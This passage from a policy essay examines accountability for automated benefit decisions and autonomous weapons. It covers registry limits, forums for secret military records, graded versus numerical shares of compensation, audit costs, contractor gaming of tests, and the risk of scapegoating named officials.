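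The proposal has several limits, most of which Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. A rule can omit something important. The system records the name of anyone who approves a case without reading it, but can't make them read it. It can't control agents outside the registry, except where registered parties refuse to deal with them. A contract between the agency and the contractor doesn't settle what either owes a claimant, who never signed it. Simulations are under way but have produced no results yet. Independent tests would be especially useful because Blycha and colleagues invite commercial discussions about the system.

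An agency can get much of the benefit without this machinery. According to Blycha and colleagues, New South Wales already requires agencies that use AI to appoint an accountable official, register each use and reassess it when its risk or function changes. In Finland, PRH publishes a deployment decision for its automated procedures. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, explains that since May 2023 the law has set requirements for design, documentation, deployment and monitoring, as well as liability for acts in office. A signed deployment decision, together with a log that the agency can't alter, would give a court most of the information it needs about the authorisation.

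### What changes for a weapon

The first two parts of the assessment are short for the drone that destroyed the flour truck, because nobody judged the target and any death gets the highest grade. No remedy can reverse a death, and a condition for suspension can only prevent later strikes, so named people have to justify the error rate, the area and the time limit while they can still refuse to launch.

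An enemy makes the effect of each choice harder to calculate. If enemy soldiers began carrying ammunition in flour trucks, the 2% error rate from earlier tests might no longer be reliable. The assessor would have to ask whether the commander should have expected this. The enemy could also exploit the conditions for suspension. If one reported civilian death grounded every drone, the enemy could stop all launches with a false report. Pausing launches only in similar places while investigators checked the report would be harder to abuse.

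Records are also a problem, especially because the Dutch framework showed that military controls are weakest during deployment. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional search-and-rescue drone with a chip that applies the mission's rules without a radio link and sends back its records when it reconnects. The drone that hit the truck will never reconnect, so its army could instead keep an exact copy of the software and settings with the launch order, and try to reproduce the mistake with pictures of similar trucks.

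Secrecy affects the choice of forum. If the army published its target-recognition settings, the enemy could disguise its trucks to avoid attack. A military court could examine the settings in closed session, but it would mainly ask whether the accused had committed an offence. A legislative committee with security clearance would be better placed to question the officials who bought the drones and accepted the 2%. An inspector outside the chain of command should hold copies of the records, so the army doesn't decide what either forum sees. The public could still learn how often the army launched such drones, which office authorised them and how many civilians they killed. The driver's family should receive compensation without having to obtain secret evidence.

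### Grades or numerical shares

The benefit assessment gives the contractor, the policy director and the official's January decision the same overall grade. That is enough to decide whom to question, but not how to divide the cost of compensating claimants. If 400 wrongful suspensions a month cost claimants $500 each, the total to be divided is $200,000 a month.

An assessor could divide the bill in proportion to the effects in the table. The contractor's share would be 100/650 (15%, or about $31,000) if the assessor counts only wrongful suspensions, and 200/650 (31%, or about $62,000) if the assessor counts all mistakes. The lower figure is more suitable for compensation because only the wrongful suspensions cost claimants money.

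The contractor's share also depends on the baseline. Suppose the policy director argued that 72, not 75, was the only realistic alternative, and that it would have prevented just 80 wrongful suspensions. The contractor's share would rise to 100/480, or 21%, even though the contractor had done nothing different. The agency can reduce such disputes by recording its options before launch. If a dispute remains, a range of 15% to 21% reflects the uncertainty better than 15.4%.

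Grades are less sensitive to the baseline, but they can still change. With 72 as the alternative, the effect of the director's choice would fall from high to medium, although the overall grade would stay the same. Grades also create sharp boundaries. For example, a choice that causes 201 wrongful suspensions gets a higher grade for effect than one that causes 199. Still, grades suit the evidence an assessor usually has, and they resemble existing legal practice. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* says legal systems have always held people accountable through a graded framework. An assessor should probably use grades to decide whom to question, and calculate a range of shares only if several parties have to divide a payment.

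### Gaming, cost and scapegoats

A contractor could game the assessment by tuning its model to the test cases or by not testing the model at all. To prevent tuning, the agency can choose the test cases itself and keep them secret. If the contractor fails to produce a test result that its contract required, the assessor can grade the contractor's knowledge as high. The agency has to list the required records in the contract, because it would be unfair to penalize the contractor for not keeping records that nobody had asked for.

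The extra work would cost the benefits agency $22,500 a month, less than 6% of the $400,000 a month that automation saves. At $50 a case (the caseworkers' $500,000 a month divided by 10,000 cases), a monthly sample of 200 would cost $10,000 and 250 escalated cases would cost $12,500. Retraining the model to measure the effect of the old data would cost more, and an assessor could reserve it for cases where the contractor might have to pay. For an agency that decides only 300 cases a month, a sample of 200 would cost almost as much as keeping the caseworkers.

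The risk of creating a scapegoat is harder to remove. A named official could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over, and Green's survey gives reason to worry that naming an official will shield the people who chose a bad system. Under Blycha and colleagues' proposal, every careless approval can be traced to a named person, even if the agency gave that person far too many cases to read. The grade for power helps only if the assessor checks it against what happened, for example by asking whether the official had ever delayed a launch and what the minister said about it. Nguyen and colleagues argue for identifying where accountability is unachievable, so that it does not fall on people who can't meet it. An assessor should therefore be willing to report that no individual had enough knowledge and power to deserve blame.

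How much an official has to fear from an assessment also depends on its consequences. Hirvonen, writing about Finland's draft law on automated decisions, asks whether official accountability could focus more on learning from mistakes and compensating people than on control through sanctions. An official who expects help in fixing a mistake has less reason to hide it. But if the official had seen the true error rate in June and done nothing until December, claimants could fairly expect a sanction as well.
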